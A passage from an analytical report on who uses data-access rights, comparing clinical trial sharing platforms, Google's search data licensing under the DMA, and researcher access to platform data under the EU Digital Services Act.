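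Brian Strom, who sat on CSDR's review panel, reported similar results with colleagues in *Data Sharing* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2016). They counted 177 proposals, of which 148 were for a new study and three were to confirm the original results. The companies could veto proposals on commercial grounds but never did. Strom told Rutgers, his university, that earlier fears of hostile re-analysis and lawsuits had not come true.

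Use has grown since then, mostly at Vivli, a nonprofit platform that now has 59 contributors of data.

| Platform and date | Trials listed | Requests | Approved | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YODA (Johnson & Johnson trials), August 2018 | 270 | 100 | 90 | 11 requests |
| CSDR, spring 2024 | 3,072 | 757 | 484 | 129 requests |
| Vivli, October 2026 | 8,711 | 2,233 | 1,054 | 646 papers |

The figures come from Ross, Waldstreicher and colleagues (2018), in *Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing*, from CSDR's *Metrics* (2024) and from Vivli (2026). Vivli had received about 621 requests by November 2022 (Clinical Research News, *Vivli To Expand Due To New Data-Sharing Policy Affecting NIH-Funded Research*, 2022) and has received about 34 a month since then. Requests to CSDR have slowed. It had received 335 by July 2017 (Applied Clinical Trials, *CSDR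 Expands Access to Data from 3,460 Clinical Trials*, 2017) and received 422 more over roughly the next six and a half years, about five a month. Some of Vivli's growth may therefore come from researchers following the data from CSDR to Vivli.

Papers appear years after the data requests behind them, so a young platform's publication rate understates how many of its requests will lead to papers. *Data sharing and reuse in clinical research* cites an earlier finding that 6.5% of Vivli's requests had led to a publication. There are now 646 papers, equivalent to 29% of requests, but this is an upper limit on the share of requests that led to a paper, since one project can produce several.

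Little public data exists on who applies. YODA's 100 requests came from 89 principal investigators, so few applied more than once. Its contract bars using the data for lawsuits or commercial interests, which excludes most of the kinds of requesters who file the bulk of FOIA requests. Vivli and CSDR publish totals but don't break them down by applicants' country or employer.

### How far the share of trials requested can mislead

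The 15.5% figure in the JAMA study depends heavily on how many trials a platform lists, though it became the standard evidence that shared trial data goes to waste. The typical proposal asked for two trials, according to Medical Xpress' *Use of open access platforms for clinical trial data* (2016). If each of the 234 proposals had asked for two trials that no other proposal requested, they would have covered 468 of the 3,255 listed trials, or 14%. That many proposals of that size could not plausibly have covered most of the list.

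YODA did much better by the same measure, with researchers requesting 183 of its 270 trials, or 68%. Ross and colleagues attribute this to YODA's policy of preparing data only after somebody asks for it, whereas other platforms prepare it in advance. The policy saves work, but it also inflates the percentage, because YODA began with a short list of trials that researchers were likely to want and added others after people inquired about them. A platform that listed every trial a company had ever run would have a far lower percentage even if it received the same requests.

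The same caution applies to the newest figure, Vivli's 5,566 "studies accessed". That would be 64% of its list if each were a different study, but the real share could be much lower if popular studies count once for every team that used them. Ohmann, Moher and colleagues, in *Status, use and impact of sharing individual participant data from clinical trials*, reviewed 98 studies published up to 2020 or drawn from other sources, and concluded from the platforms' metrics that researchers had not requested a large majority of the data.

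### Which causes fit the trial platforms

Navar's team blamed a lack of money for analysis and a lack of awareness, which Applied Clinical Trials quotes them as calling a "failure to get the word out". Lack of awareness may well have been the main problem in 2015, but that is harder to believe now. Visitors to Vivli have searched its list 386,066 times, about 173 searches for every request. Some of those searches must be repeats or automated, but plenty of people evidently find the list and don't apply. Strom suggested a wider survey to learn why.

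Some researchers probably want trials that aren't listed. Up to September 2022, researchers using CSDR asked companies about roughly 1,790 trials that the site did not list. The companies agreed to 726 and turned down 1,034. Researchers asked for these trials while most of the listed ones went unused, which is strong evidence of a mismatch between what companies offered and what researchers wanted. The mismatch is even plainer for Medtronic, a maker of medical devices. It shared its trials of a bone-growth protein through YODA, received four requests, none after January 2014, and withdrew the data in 2015.

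Many CSDR applicants also give up. Of its 757 proposals, 374 reached the point where the data was ready. The platform or its panel turned down 117, some with advice to try again, and 44 were still in progress. Applicants withdrew or stopped replying in 218 cases, almost twice the number of refusals, and four more would not accept the contract. Vivli's applicants have withdrawn 865 requests, against 281 denials. The difficulty on these platforms is the work involved rather than a fee, which YODA has never charged.

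Of the 82 YODA teams that received data, 19 abandoned their projects because they had no time or lacked the statistical skill to use the secure system. Users complained to YODA that the system was hard to learn and sometimes closed without warning, losing their work. It also made it hard to combine trials from different companies, and 45 of the 100 requests were for such pooled analyses.

But not every withdrawal is a sign that the process was too burdensome. When YODA recorded the reasons for eight closed requests, two researchers had found that the data couldn't answer their question, three couldn't download it as they wished, two hadn't replied to questions, and only one cited a lack of resources. Two withdrawn requests became direct collaborations with Johnson & Johnson, which may be better for the researchers but not for anyone hoping for an independent check.

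Fear of refusal has the least support as an explanation for why so few people request data. *Disclosure of individual patient data* (2016) collects approval rates from four early sources, all between 92% and 95%, and YODA had rejected nobody by 2018. Vivli is stricter and has denied 21% of the requests it has decided, up from 15% in 2022. Researchers who expect to be turned away are still mostly mistaken, but it is not known how many expect this.

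### Data that people use, and trials that nobody checks

Few researchers have applied to the platforms to check companies' results, though campaigners for data sharing wanted outsiders to do so. The platforms' totals don't show this second kind of non-use. YODA had the highest share of such requests, with 24 of its 100 aiming at least partly to validate earlier research. *Social media attention and citations of published outputs from re-use*, which studied the published outputs from the three main platforms, found only three published re-analyses. Navar attributed this to scientists preferring new work to repeating someone else's, so this part of the non-use mostly reflects a lack of interest. More publicity would probably bring more new studies but hardly any more checks.

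Medtronic's data allows a comparison between commissioned and requested research, because YODA commissioned two independent re-analyses of it before opening it to applicants. By 2018 other papers had cited those two 299 and 233 times. The two papers that came from requests had been cited three and five times. The commissioned papers had a three-year head start and appeared in a leading journal, so the gap overstates the difference in quality or importance. Still, the widely cited re-analyses were done because someone had a budget and a mandate for them.

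### Google's search data

Almost nobody took up a right to search data under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law on the largest technology companies, although those entitled to the data certainly knew about the right. Article 6(11) requires Google to give rival search engines access to data on what people search for, what results they see and what they click, with the searchers' identities removed. The aim is competition rather than scrutiny. Google both holds the data and decides who qualifies for it.

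Google opened its programme in March 2024. To apply, a company had to run a search engine, be financially sound, have a record of protecting user data, not be controlled by a state outside the European Economic Area, and not sell search engine optimisation. Google excluded AI chatbots that search the web. By July 2026 the programme had one licensee, which had bought only a small sample, according to the trade news site PPC Land, which read through the European Commission's decision.

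The price was high for small companies. Google charged €1.50 to €9 per thousand queries, depending on the buyer's search revenue in the EEA, or roughly €1.6 million to €9.9 million for each quarter's full file. A search engine with €40 million in such revenue would have paid about €6.4 million a year, or 16% of that revenue, compared with about 2% for one with €2 billion. Buyers could pay less for a 10% or 50% sample, or for data from single countries.

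The data they bought was limited. Google released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the past 13 months. This removed 90% to 100% of distinct queries but only 30% to 40% of total search volume, because popular searches repeat so often. Rivals wanted the rare queries, since they already see plenty of popular ones themselves. The data was also four and a half months old on average.

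Lack of awareness can't explain why only one company signed up, because the Commission consulted more than 20 outside parties and reported significant interest from rival search engines. The remaining explanations are the data's poor contents, its price, the ban on chatbots, and the availability of a substitute, since most smaller search engines already buy ready-made results from a larger partner such as Microsoft. In the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, a set of questions and answers, officials blame the contents and the ban. The officials were arguing against Google's offer, but the 16% supports them on price and the filter supports them on contents. The number of applicants would help settle the question, because many applicants and a single licensee would suggest that the terms drove companies away, but the Commission redacted that number.

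Its decision of 16 July 2026 rewrote the terms.

| | Google's offer from 2024 | After the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Search engines, without AI chatbots | Both, with 50,000 monthly EU users and either two years of service in the EU or, for newer firms, over €50 million in investment |
| Filter on queries | Removes 90–100% of distinct queries | Main filter removes 10–20%; others remove more |
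| Age of data | 4.5 months on average | Daily batches, at least seven days old |
| Price | By the buyer's revenue | Google's added costs plus a limited return, with a possible extra margin for very large buyers |
| Maximum term | Three years | Five years |
| Outside audit | Not a general condition | Before access and at least yearly |

The changes cut some costs but add another, because a company must now keep the data in a separate, closely logged environment and pay an independent auditor to confirm this before it has seen the full file. The new pricing could also discourage early applicants, because buyers split the shared set-up costs and a company that expects few others to join has a reason to stay out. If those costs came to €10 million (an invented figure), ten buyers would owe €1 million each, but two would owe €5 million each.

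Sharing is due to begin in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). Because the Commission changed nearly everything at once, a rise in licensees would not show which obstacle had mattered most, but demand for Google's data samples might. Google lists three on its programme page: 1,000 rows for free, a synthetic dataset for a fee, and 5% of the real data for a fee and subject to an audit. If rivals took the free rows and the synthetic data but not the 5%, the audit would be the likely deterrent. If they didn't take even the free rows, they would probably be content with the results they buy elsewhere.

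Google appealed the decision in September, arguing that the new rules protect searchers' privacy too weakly, according to Schwartz (2026) in *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*. During the public consultation it had contacted more than 60 outside parties, and it later confirmed that it had paid several of those who responded. Here the steering came from the company that holds the data rather than from a rich requester, and it was aimed at the rules rather than the queue of requests. DuckDuckGo, a smaller search engine, is concerned that licensees must pass audits while Google reports the costs that set the price, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*. The Commission may audit those costs but doesn't have to.

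### Why UK Biobank is busy

UK Biobank, a British charity, holds health records, genetic data, blood tests and scans from about half a million people who volunteered between the ages of 40 and 69. It opened to applicants in 2012, a year before CSDR. Any researcher with a health project in the public interest can apply, including company researchers. Researchers have published well over 10,000 papers using its data, compared with 129 published projects from CSDR in almost eleven years.

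Most of UK Biobank's users work outside Britain. The Guardian reported in 2025 that about one in five successful applications came from China. Universities and hospitals account for most projects, but drug companies are also important users. Several paid to sequence the volunteers' genes and in return got the results some months before everyone else.

Vivli's trials cover 6.37 million participants, more than twelve times as many as UK Biobank, so the number of people in the data does not explain the difference. But Vivli's participants are spread over 8,711 studies averaging about 730 people each. UK Biobank's staff clean and code one dataset and give everyone the same variables in the same format, so one team's methods are useful to the next. Trial data comes in whatever format each company used at the time. Even Medtronic's trials of a single product used different formats, and researchers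 had to recode the data before combining it.

Applicants to UK Biobank can also find out beforehand what they will get, because a public catalogue lists each variable and how many volunteers have a value for it. Trial platforms offer less certainty. Wilson and Huser (2021), in *Discoverability of information on clinical trial data-sharing platforms*, looked up ten datasets on each of seven platforms and found some sort of preview on all seven, but previews can leave out important details. One YODA applicant who wanted to study why cancer patients had failed trial screening learned only during the review that the trials had not always recorded the reason.

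UK Biobank charges a few thousand pounds for a project of several years, plus computing costs, while the drug-trial platforms are generally free. Researchers still pay for UK Biobank and make little use of the trial platforms, which suggests that a modest fee deters far fewer people than unfamiliar data does. Google's fee for its search data was hundreds of times higher than UK Biobank's, so it could still have been the main deterrent there.

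Speed probably matters less. CSDR received 47 proposals in 2021. Four had led to data by the time of its count, and those took five and a half months on average. Company checks took about two months, the contract 1.4 months, the panel's review one month, and data preparation less than a month. UK Biobank's applicants also wait for a review, but the data is ready when they are approved, and a broad project can keep producing papers from it for years.

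BioLINCC, an older American archive supported by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, received 370 requests between 2000 and 2016 for data from a collection that grew to 100 trials, and 30% of the requests led to at least one paper, according to *Data sharing in clinical trials*. It received about ten times as many requests per trial per year as CSDR did up to 2017. That may be because the institute's trials, which averaged about 3,500 participants, were bigger and better known.

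UK Biobank's thousands of users are studying disease rather than checking UK Biobank. If the trial platforms copied its catalogue and coding, they would most likely attract more new studies, which already make up most of their requests. To encourage re-analyses, Navar instead asked for dedicated funding for validation studies and a commitment from journals to publish them whether or not they confirm the original result.

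## Researchers' access to online platforms

Researchers leave most shared drug-trial data unused, but those who study social media want data that companies keep making harder or impossible to get. Until 2023 they depended almost entirely on schemes that the platforms ran voluntarily. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has since created two legal routes, one to data already public on a platform and another, open since October 2025, to non-public data.

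### The voluntary schemes

Social Science One was the most carefully designed of the voluntary schemes. Facebook launched it in April 2018 with two American professors, Gary King and Nathaniel Persily, a few weeks after the press revealed that Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Academics would choose the projects by peer review, charitable foundations would pay for them, and Facebook would supply the data with no right to approve the results. In April 2019 more than 60 researchers at 30 institutions were selected. But Facebook still controlled what data they received and when. It did not release the main dataset, on some 38 million web links that people had shared, until February 2020, and by then the foundations had threatened to withdraw. In September 2021 the company admitted that it had mistakenly left about half of its American users out of the data.

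Twitter, now X, ran a simpler scheme from January 2021. Anyone at a university from master's student upwards could apply with a specific non-commercial project. Successful applicants could search the platform's whole archive and download up to ten million posts a month through its API for free. Academics used it widely to study misinformation, social psychology and emergencies, according to Halil, Kollnig and Tamò-Larrieux (2025), in *Regulating pressing systemic risks*. In 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company, it announced the end of free access (Mimizuka, 2025, *Post-Post-API Age*). Halil and colleagues put the price of X's enterprise access at about $42,000 a month.

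Journalists relied on CrowdTangle, a tool that showed how public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Meta, which owns both platforms, gave newsrooms free access, and later academics and nonprofits, then closed the tool in August 2024, a few months before the American presidential election. Academics and nonprofit researchers can apply to use its replacement, the Meta Content Library, but most commercial newsrooms cannot.

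Meta and TikTok have the most restrictive research tools of the platforms that Democracy Reporting International (2025), a Berlin nonprofit, analysed. Researchers who use the API of Meta's Content Library can export only aggregated results. TikTok makes civil society researchers work in an online clean room, where it audits every script they run and lets them export only aggregated results. Some access terms also fix the research question and timetable in advance, which does not suit journalists, who usually change their questions as they learn more.

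| Scheme | Who got in | How it ended or narrowed |
|---|---|---|
| Social Science One, 2018 | Academics chosen by peer review | Data nearly two years late, then found to omit half of US users |
| Twitter's academic API, 2021 | University researchers, from master's students up | Free access ended in 2023 |
| CrowdTangle | Newsrooms, later academics and nonprofits | Closed in August 2024 |
| Meta Content Library, 2023 | Academic and nonprofit researchers | Still open; exports limited |
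| TikTok's research API, 2023 | Academics first; civil society through a clean room | Still open; limits on keeping and sharing data |

Researchers who gained access were still not independent of the company, which steered the research as Google did with its search data. For the 2020 American election, Meta and outside academics ran joint experiments. In one, some users saw posts in date order instead of the order chosen by Meta's algorithm. But Meta had temporarily changed the algorithm around the election, so the academics were comparing the date-order feed with an unusual version of the normal feed. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, a commentary by researchers who took part in EU policy work, cites the project as an example of how undisclosed changes can bias results, and calls such arrangements "independence by permission".

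When an access scheme shrinks, many researchers turn to other sources. In *Access to Data for Researchers* (2024), a survey by the Central European media observatory CEDMO, 54 researchers named 30 different tools. The Meta Content Library and Gerulata Juno, a commercial monitoring product, were named most often, with eight mentions each. So some academics now pay a company to collect data they could once get free from the platform, and those without the budget presumably do smaller studies or none.

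### Public data, where the platform decides

Since 2023, Article 40(12) of the DSA has required the largest platforms to give researchers access to publicly accessible data on their services, without undue delay and in real time where technically possible. Applicants need not belong to a university, but they must meet most of the other conditions set for vetted researchers. They must use the data to study *systemic risks* in the EU, a legal category that includes the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children.

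Researchers apply directly to the platform, which decides whether to grant the request. The regulator cannot make the request on a researcher's behalf, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. Each platform writes its own form. X's has 11 required fields and Meta's has 53 questions, according to Tech Policy Press' *In Critical Condition*. A very short form makes incomplete applications more likely, and these are easy to turn down. Long forms are a serious burden for anyone comparing several platforms.

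Data on how many applications succeed come from two sources. The DSA 40 Data Access Collaboratory, a project led from the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, collects voluntary reports from researchers. It had tracked 46 applications, of which platforms had approved 20 and rejected 14, according to Too Long Didn't Read's *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers*. TikTok and YouTube also publish their own approval rates under an EU code of conduct on disinformation, which X left in 2023.

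| Platform | Researchers' reports | Platform's figure, July–December 2024 | Platform's figure, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 11 of 13 approved | 34% approved | 76% approved |
| YouTube | No separate figure | 33% approved | 61% approved |
| X | 11 of 23 rejected | None | None |

LK Seiling, who coordinates the tracker, thinks the true rejection rate is higher than the researchers' reports suggest. TikTok's own figures fit that view, at least for 2024. The platforms' figures also show that approval rates about doubled within six months at both companies. The companies may have relaxed their checks, applicants may have learned what to write, or people with weaker cases may have stopped applying.

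Undecided applications could explain why reports of X's rejection rate differ. X rejected 11 of 23 applications, or 48%, but in March 2026 Seiling and a colleague, Sophia Graf, told a conference that X rejects about three quarters, according to Bruns's notes in *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms* (2026). Twelve of the 46 applications had been neither approved nor rejected. If eight of those were with X, it had rejected 11 of the 15 it had decided, or 73%.

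In the same talk, Seiling and Graf said that some platforms reject researchers for reasons the DSA does not allow. Even approved applicants often find the data incomplete when they compare it with posts they collected themselves. The computer scientist Anda Iamnitchi told the press that colleagues often cannot reproduce a dataset drawn from a platform's API, and so cannot check the work for errors.

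The best figures on how much of the requested data researchers receive come from the *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025), which the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, ran from March to May 2025. Of the 116 researchers who answered, 84 had worked with platform data before, but only 27 of those had used a platform's own access programme. Two of the 27 received everything they asked for, 16 received part of it and nine received nothing. Of all 116, 47% had collected data by *scraping*, or using software to copy it from public web pages. Scraping is therefore a substitute for the official route, but it is legally risky because many platforms' terms forbid it.

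### Non-public data, where a regulator decides

Article 40(4) goes much further, letting researchers request the results of a platform's tests of new features, records of removed posts, the recommendations shown to users, or internal documents. The Irish regulator must approve most requests, because 15 of the 25 services that the Commission had designated as very large by September 2025 have their EU base in Ireland. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) reports that the Commission has since added three more, including ChatGPT.

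An application goes through six steps, which Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a note by an Irish law firm, sets out for Ireland:

1. The researcher files an application for one platform on an EU portal. It can go to the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base or, for researchers in the EU, to the one in their own country.
2. The home regulator, if the researcher chose that one, writes an initial assessment and passes the file on. Its opinion does not bind anyone.
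3. The regulator in the platform's country checks seven conditions and normally has 80 working days to decide.
4. If the application passes, the regulator sends the platform a *reasoned request*, an order that specifies which data it must share and how.
5. The platform has 15 days to ask for a change, on one of two grounds. Either it does not have the data, or handing the data over would seriously endanger its security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the regulator has 15 days to rule on it. The platform can also seek mediation or go to court.
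6. The researchers and the platform sign any agreements they need, and the data arrives. The regulator keeps checking that the researchers meet the conditions and can end their access if they stop doing so.

The platform still has the data and must provide it. Social Science One failed at this step, after outsiders had chosen the researchers. Facebook had only promised to share its data, whereas a platform that ignores a reasoned request is breaking the law.

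Researchers also have to request specific data without knowing what the platforms collect, according to Seiling, Iglesias Keller and colleagues (2025) in *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*. The Act requires platforms to publish data catalogues to help with this. Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, told a conference in September 2026 that the catalogues remain superficial, according to Bruns (2026) in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. UK Biobank's catalogue, by comparison, lets applicants see what data they will get.

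### Few applications and no approvals

Researchers tried to use Article 40(4) long before the procedure existed. On 17 February 2024, the day the DSA became fully applicable, the German nonprofit AlgorithmWatch filed a request about chatbots and the coming European elections. Between March and June, Halil and colleagues sent each of the 27 national regulators a request about how platforms such as YouTube, Zalando and Wikipedia handle illegal content. They attached a data management plan that their university's data protection officer had approved, but obtained no meaningful data. One regulator told them that its national procedural law did not allow it to consider a request in a foreign language. The Commission had not yet issued its detailed rules, so these results show the delay in putting the right into practice and don't show how regulators would treat a proper application.

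The portal opened on 28 October 2025, 20 months after the law had become fully applicable. The Irish regulator had reason to expect many applications, because 89% of the researchers in its survey (103 people) planned to apply. They expected to file 602 applications in the first year, 448 of them in the first six months. That is almost six each, with one application per platform.

By 19 May 2026, nearly seven months after applications opened, national regulators had received 49 applications in total, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). That is 11% of the number that 103 people alone had planned to submit, even though researchers anywhere in the world could apply. Most of the 49 asked for data from social media platforms, on subjects such as illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features.

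The survey's respondents had all heard of the right and nearly all said they wanted to use it, so lack of awareness cannot explain the shortfall among them. Some of the shortfall is surely due to optimism, because it is easy to say in a survey that one will apply. The regulator also recruited respondents through research networks and asked them to pass the survey on, which probably reached the keenest people. The rest may be due to the work involved, the expectation of refusal, or a decision to wait until somebody else had shown the process worked. Waiting would have been reasonable, since the first wave of decisions was not due until late February 2026 and the first one to become public was a rejection.

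Nobody had obtained data by May. A Commission official, Victor Alamercery, said that regulators were getting closer to granting access after a difficult start (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). Matheson wrote about a month later that the Irish regulator had not yet sent any platform a reasoned request. On 16 September, Weller said that regulators had still not approved any application for non-public data, and that they examine each one closely over several rounds of questions. No approval seems to have been announced between then and early December.

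AlgorithmWatch is one of the applicants still waiting, as far as the public record shows. In the week the portal opened, it asked for data on Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above the links in Google's search results. *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* describes the group's concern that news sites will lose the visits that pay for their reporting if readers stop at the summary. It also reports that, in the group's own tests, several summaries still named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor after he had left office. AlgorithmWatch requested figures on how many people still visit websites after a search and how many read only the summary.

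AlgorithmWatch sent this request to the German regulator, which can only give an opinion before passing it to Ireland, where Google has its EU base. The group's account describes an application and mentions no data. Weller's statement came more than ten months later and covered every applicant. AlgorithmWatch is therefore not yet using access to Google's internal data.

### An application that failed five of seven conditions

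On the day the portal opened, the legal scholar Catalina Goanta applied with Anda Iamnitchi and another computer scientist. They wanted to study how paid influencers and political livestreams on TikTok had helped candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election, which the country's constitutional court annulled. The European Commission had already opened an investigation into TikTok over the election, so it was easy to argue that there was a systemic risk. The team asked for public posts that TikTok's API did not return properly, and for non-public data such as users' reports of posts and TikTok's internal enforcement guidelines.

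The team was better prepared than most applicants. Its members worked at two Dutch universities and had published on the DSA, and two had rehearsed the procedure with regulators and other parties in a pilot hosted by the European Research Council. They reused the kind of data management plan that had won them research grants. They filed with the Dutch regulator and expected Dutch administrative law to apply, but the Irish regulator decided the application under Irish law and rejected it on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days. *If at first you don't succeed*, by Goanta and Iamnitchi, lists the five conditions the application failed.

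| Condition in Article 40(8) | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Belongs to a research organisation | Failed: the proof was not in a language the regulator accepts |
| Independent of commercial interests | Failed: too little explanation |
| Discloses funding | Not among the failures |
| Can meet security, data protection and confidentiality requirements | Failed: not proved sufficiently |
| Data and time frames are necessary and proportionate | Failed: not justified enough |
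| Research serves to understand systemic risks in the EU | Not among the failures |
| Will publish results free of charge | Failed: unclear what they would publish, given data protection |

The regulator does not seem to have objected to the research itself, since the condition on systemic risk is one of the two missing from their list. The first failure was the most avoidable. All three worked full-time at universities, but their documents were not in English or Irish, the only languages the regulator accepts.

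Goanta and Iamnitchi took much of the blame. They had applied before the Irish regulator published its guidance for applicants, partly to test the system, and they concluded that they had written a grant proposal when they needed a legal file. Grant proposals are mostly written by academics for academics, but a public authority deciding on data access must be able to defend its decision in court against a platform's lawyers, so it needs evidence for each condition. They advise others to wait until they are ready, because a weak application also adds to the Irish regulator's queue.

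### Who can put together a legal file

Goanta and Iamnitchi describe the application as an institutional one "with a researcher's face". They recommend involving the university's data protection officer, information security officers, data managers and lawyers from the start. If the team works at several universities, the universities may also need a contract that settles who is liable if data leaks. Weller adds that applicants need a data management plan, an assessment of the risks to the people in the data, and security that meets international standards.

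In the Irish survey, most researchers had at least some of this help:

| Available at the researcher's organisation | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| IT specialists | 85% |
| Ethics committee | 85% |
| Data protection officer or similar | 79% |
| Legal or contract services | 74% |
| Secure environment for processing sensitive data | 39% |

These figures probably overstate the support available to researchers in general, because 82% of the respondents came from universities and only 12% from nongovernmental organisations. They also show whether a service exists, not whether a lawyer has time to learn Irish administrative law for one project. Even in this sample, only two in five had the secure environment that the regulator may require for the most sensitive data. The others can rent one or work inside the platform's own, but researchers in TikTok's clean room have to let the company they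 are studying audit every script.

Money is an obstacle as well. When asked about barriers, 58% of respondents named secure funding, 47% the application process and 45% the compliance requirements. Only 16% had full funding for their planned applications, and another 16% had partial funding. For a further 20%, funding was still in progress or depended on getting the data. Funders want to know that a project will have its data before they pay for it, but the project needs money to prepare the application and secure the data. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* concludes that this works against early-career researchers and those at poorer institutions.

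Delays make access harder still. If Goanta's team had needed a month to correct its application, the second answer would have been due in about mid-July 2026, more than eight months after the first attempt and before the platform had raised any objections of its own. A professor can work on other projects in the meantime, but a doctoral student on a three-year contract would have used up almost a quarter of the contract.

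Fear is another burden on researchers, and it is harder to measure. In the Irish survey, 43% worried about legal, personal or safety consequences of studying the platforms. Platforms have occasionally hinted at legal action against researchers and nonprofits, according to the same commentary. A large university can deal with a legal threat much more easily than a nonprofit with five staff.

Galanter's distinction between repeat players and one-shotters fits this procedure well. Much of the work in a university's first application goes into things it can use again, such as security certificates, standard contracts and a lawyer who now knows the rules. Its second application should cost far less than another university's first. Unlike under FOIA, the repeat players will not be companies, because anyone with a commercial interest fails the second condition. They will more likely be a few large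 universities and research institutes. These institutions will have an advantage, but they will not have captured the procedure as long as one university's success does not take a place from another. So far, nobody has succeeded.

Some organisations are trying to share their experience of data requests more widely. GESIS now advises applicants, AlgorithmWatch helps researchers and journalists draft requests, and the DSA 40 Data Access Collaboratory gathers reports on what happens to those requests. MuckRock does much the same for people who file freedom-of-information requests. If these services work, a small university could draw on their expertise, but it would still need somewhere secure to store the data.

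### The case for strict proof

The Irish regulator accepts that the procedure is complex and will take researchers significant effort, but says the burden depends on what they ask for. It treats a request for anonymous totals as lower risk than one for personal data or commercial secrets, and expects applicants to show that they have technical, organisational and legal protections suited to the data. It has a dedicated team of academics to handle these applications, and has encouraged universities to review the support they give researchers.

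Some of the survey's findings support the regulator's side. Researchers expected to ask for data that directly identifies people in 34% of cases, and for data with the names replaced by codes in 53%. 67% expected to collect data through an API and 61% to have it sent to their organisation's servers, while only a third expected to work in a platform's secure environment and a third in an independent one. Many were evidently planning to keep sensitive data on their own systems.

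Carelessness with such data has caused harm before. Cambridge Analytica got its Facebook data from Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University academic whose personality quiz collected information on the people who took it and on their friends. Facebook estimated that as many as 87 million people were affected. Goanta and Iamnitchi have more reason than most to resent the Irish regulator's standard, but they defend it, writing that citizens would be disappointed if access to such sensitive data came without strict safeguards.

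Platforms make a similar but less credible argument. They told the Commission that their data was too sensitive to trust researchers with, but Weller pointed out that the same companies regularly sell data.

The regulator's strongest case is for requiring evidence that a server is secure, because this protects the people in the data. It has the least reason to fail a full-time university employee on affiliation because of the language of a document. Doing so protects nobody, though an authority that a platform may take to court does need documents it can read. Letting applicants correct that kind of mistake within the 80 days would take little effort, and Weller's account of several rounds of questions suggests that regulators may now be doing so.

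Safeguards can also make findings harder to check and publish. Researchers may have to sign confidentiality agreements before they see commercially sensitive data, which could prevent other academics from checking the findings against it. Goanta and Iamnitchi expect that an ordinary journal article may not be suitable at all for the most sensitive data, which would remove academics' main reason to apply for access.

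### Enforcement so far

The European Commission enforces both routes, but so far it has acted only on public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA, for obstructing researchers' access, giving paying users a misleading blue tick and keeping a defective archive of advertisements. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the Commission found that X had applied restrictive eligibility rules, delayed its reviews, set tight quotas and blocked independent data collection. X also had too few staff to handle the requests.

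The Commission's reasoning matters more to researchers than the fine. It decided that a platform may not use prices to restrict research, reject researchers because of where they work or live, or ban scraping in its terms of service. It also rejected X's narrow definition of systemic risk. If the courts uphold this reasoning, scraping becomes a much safer fallback for researchers whom a platform has refused. X had until mid-April 2026 to submit a corrective plan.

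In October 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had also made it too burdensome for researchers to get public data. AliExpress, the Chinese online marketplace, avoided a decision against it by making binding commitments. Penalties may explain part of the improvement in approval rates, but TikTok's and YouTube's rates rose in the first half of 2025, before the Commission had fined anyone.

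A platform can break the rules on access to non-public data only once a regulator has sent it a reasoned request, and the Irish regulator had sent none by the summer of 2026. The platform that receives the first request may well contest it. Matheson, a law firm that advises companies, expects case law to develop quickly and warns clients that they have little time to bring a challenge. The first researchers whose applications succeed could therefore wait months for a lawsuit between the platform and the regulator to end.

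### A British plan with three routes

Britain left the EU before the DSA was adopted and has no equivalent in operation, so it can learn from Article 40. In September 2026 a taskforce of researchers, regulators, funders and civil society groups, led by the universities of Sheffield and Cambridge, finished a year's work on how to get data for research into online harms. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026), by the lead author of the taskforce's report, sets out its conclusions. The taskforce found that no single mechanism would be enough and recommended developing three together.

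Scraping is already common, so it mainly needs legal certainty, through clearer guidance soon and perhaps statutory protection for public-interest research later. Data donation, in which people give researchers their own files, needs standard procedures and could eventually become continuous instead of a one-off download. The third and largest proposal is an independent intermediary, set up by law, that would obtain data from the platforms for researchers who cannot get it through scraping or donation. The three routes complement each other because scraping reaches only public posts and donation reaches only people who volunteer.

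An intermediary could also remove some of the obstacles that favour large universities. If it ran a single secure environment, a small nonprofit would not have to build its own, and the same lawyers could negotiate with the platforms every time. The benefit depends on who pays, and on whether applicants have to prove less to the intermediary than they now prove to the Irish regulator. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows ministers to create a framework for researchers' access, but they have not yet decided on its governance, funding and technical design.

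## Rules and tools that change who asks

Applicants for non-public data under the DSA need support from lawyers and data protection staff, but much smaller obstacles can also change who uses a right to information. Ireland introduced a €15 charge on freedom-of-information requests in 2003 and dropped it in 2014. Its officials count requests by type of requester, so the figures show which groups stopped asking after the charge began and which returned after it ended.

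### The Irish fee

From July 2003, a request cost €15, an internal review by the same public body cost €75, and an appeal to the Information Commissioner, who reviews refusals, cost €150. A requester who went through all three stages paid €240. People who wanted only their own records paid nothing.

In *Review of the Operation of the Freedom of Information (Amendment) Act 2003* (2004), Emily O'Reilly, then Ireland's Information Commissioner, studied the effect on 37 public bodies by comparing the first quarter of 2003 with the first quarter of 2004. The later columns below give yearly totals for all public bodies, from the Office of the Information Commissioner's *Information Commissioner Annual Report 2013*, *Annual Report 2016* (2017) and *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

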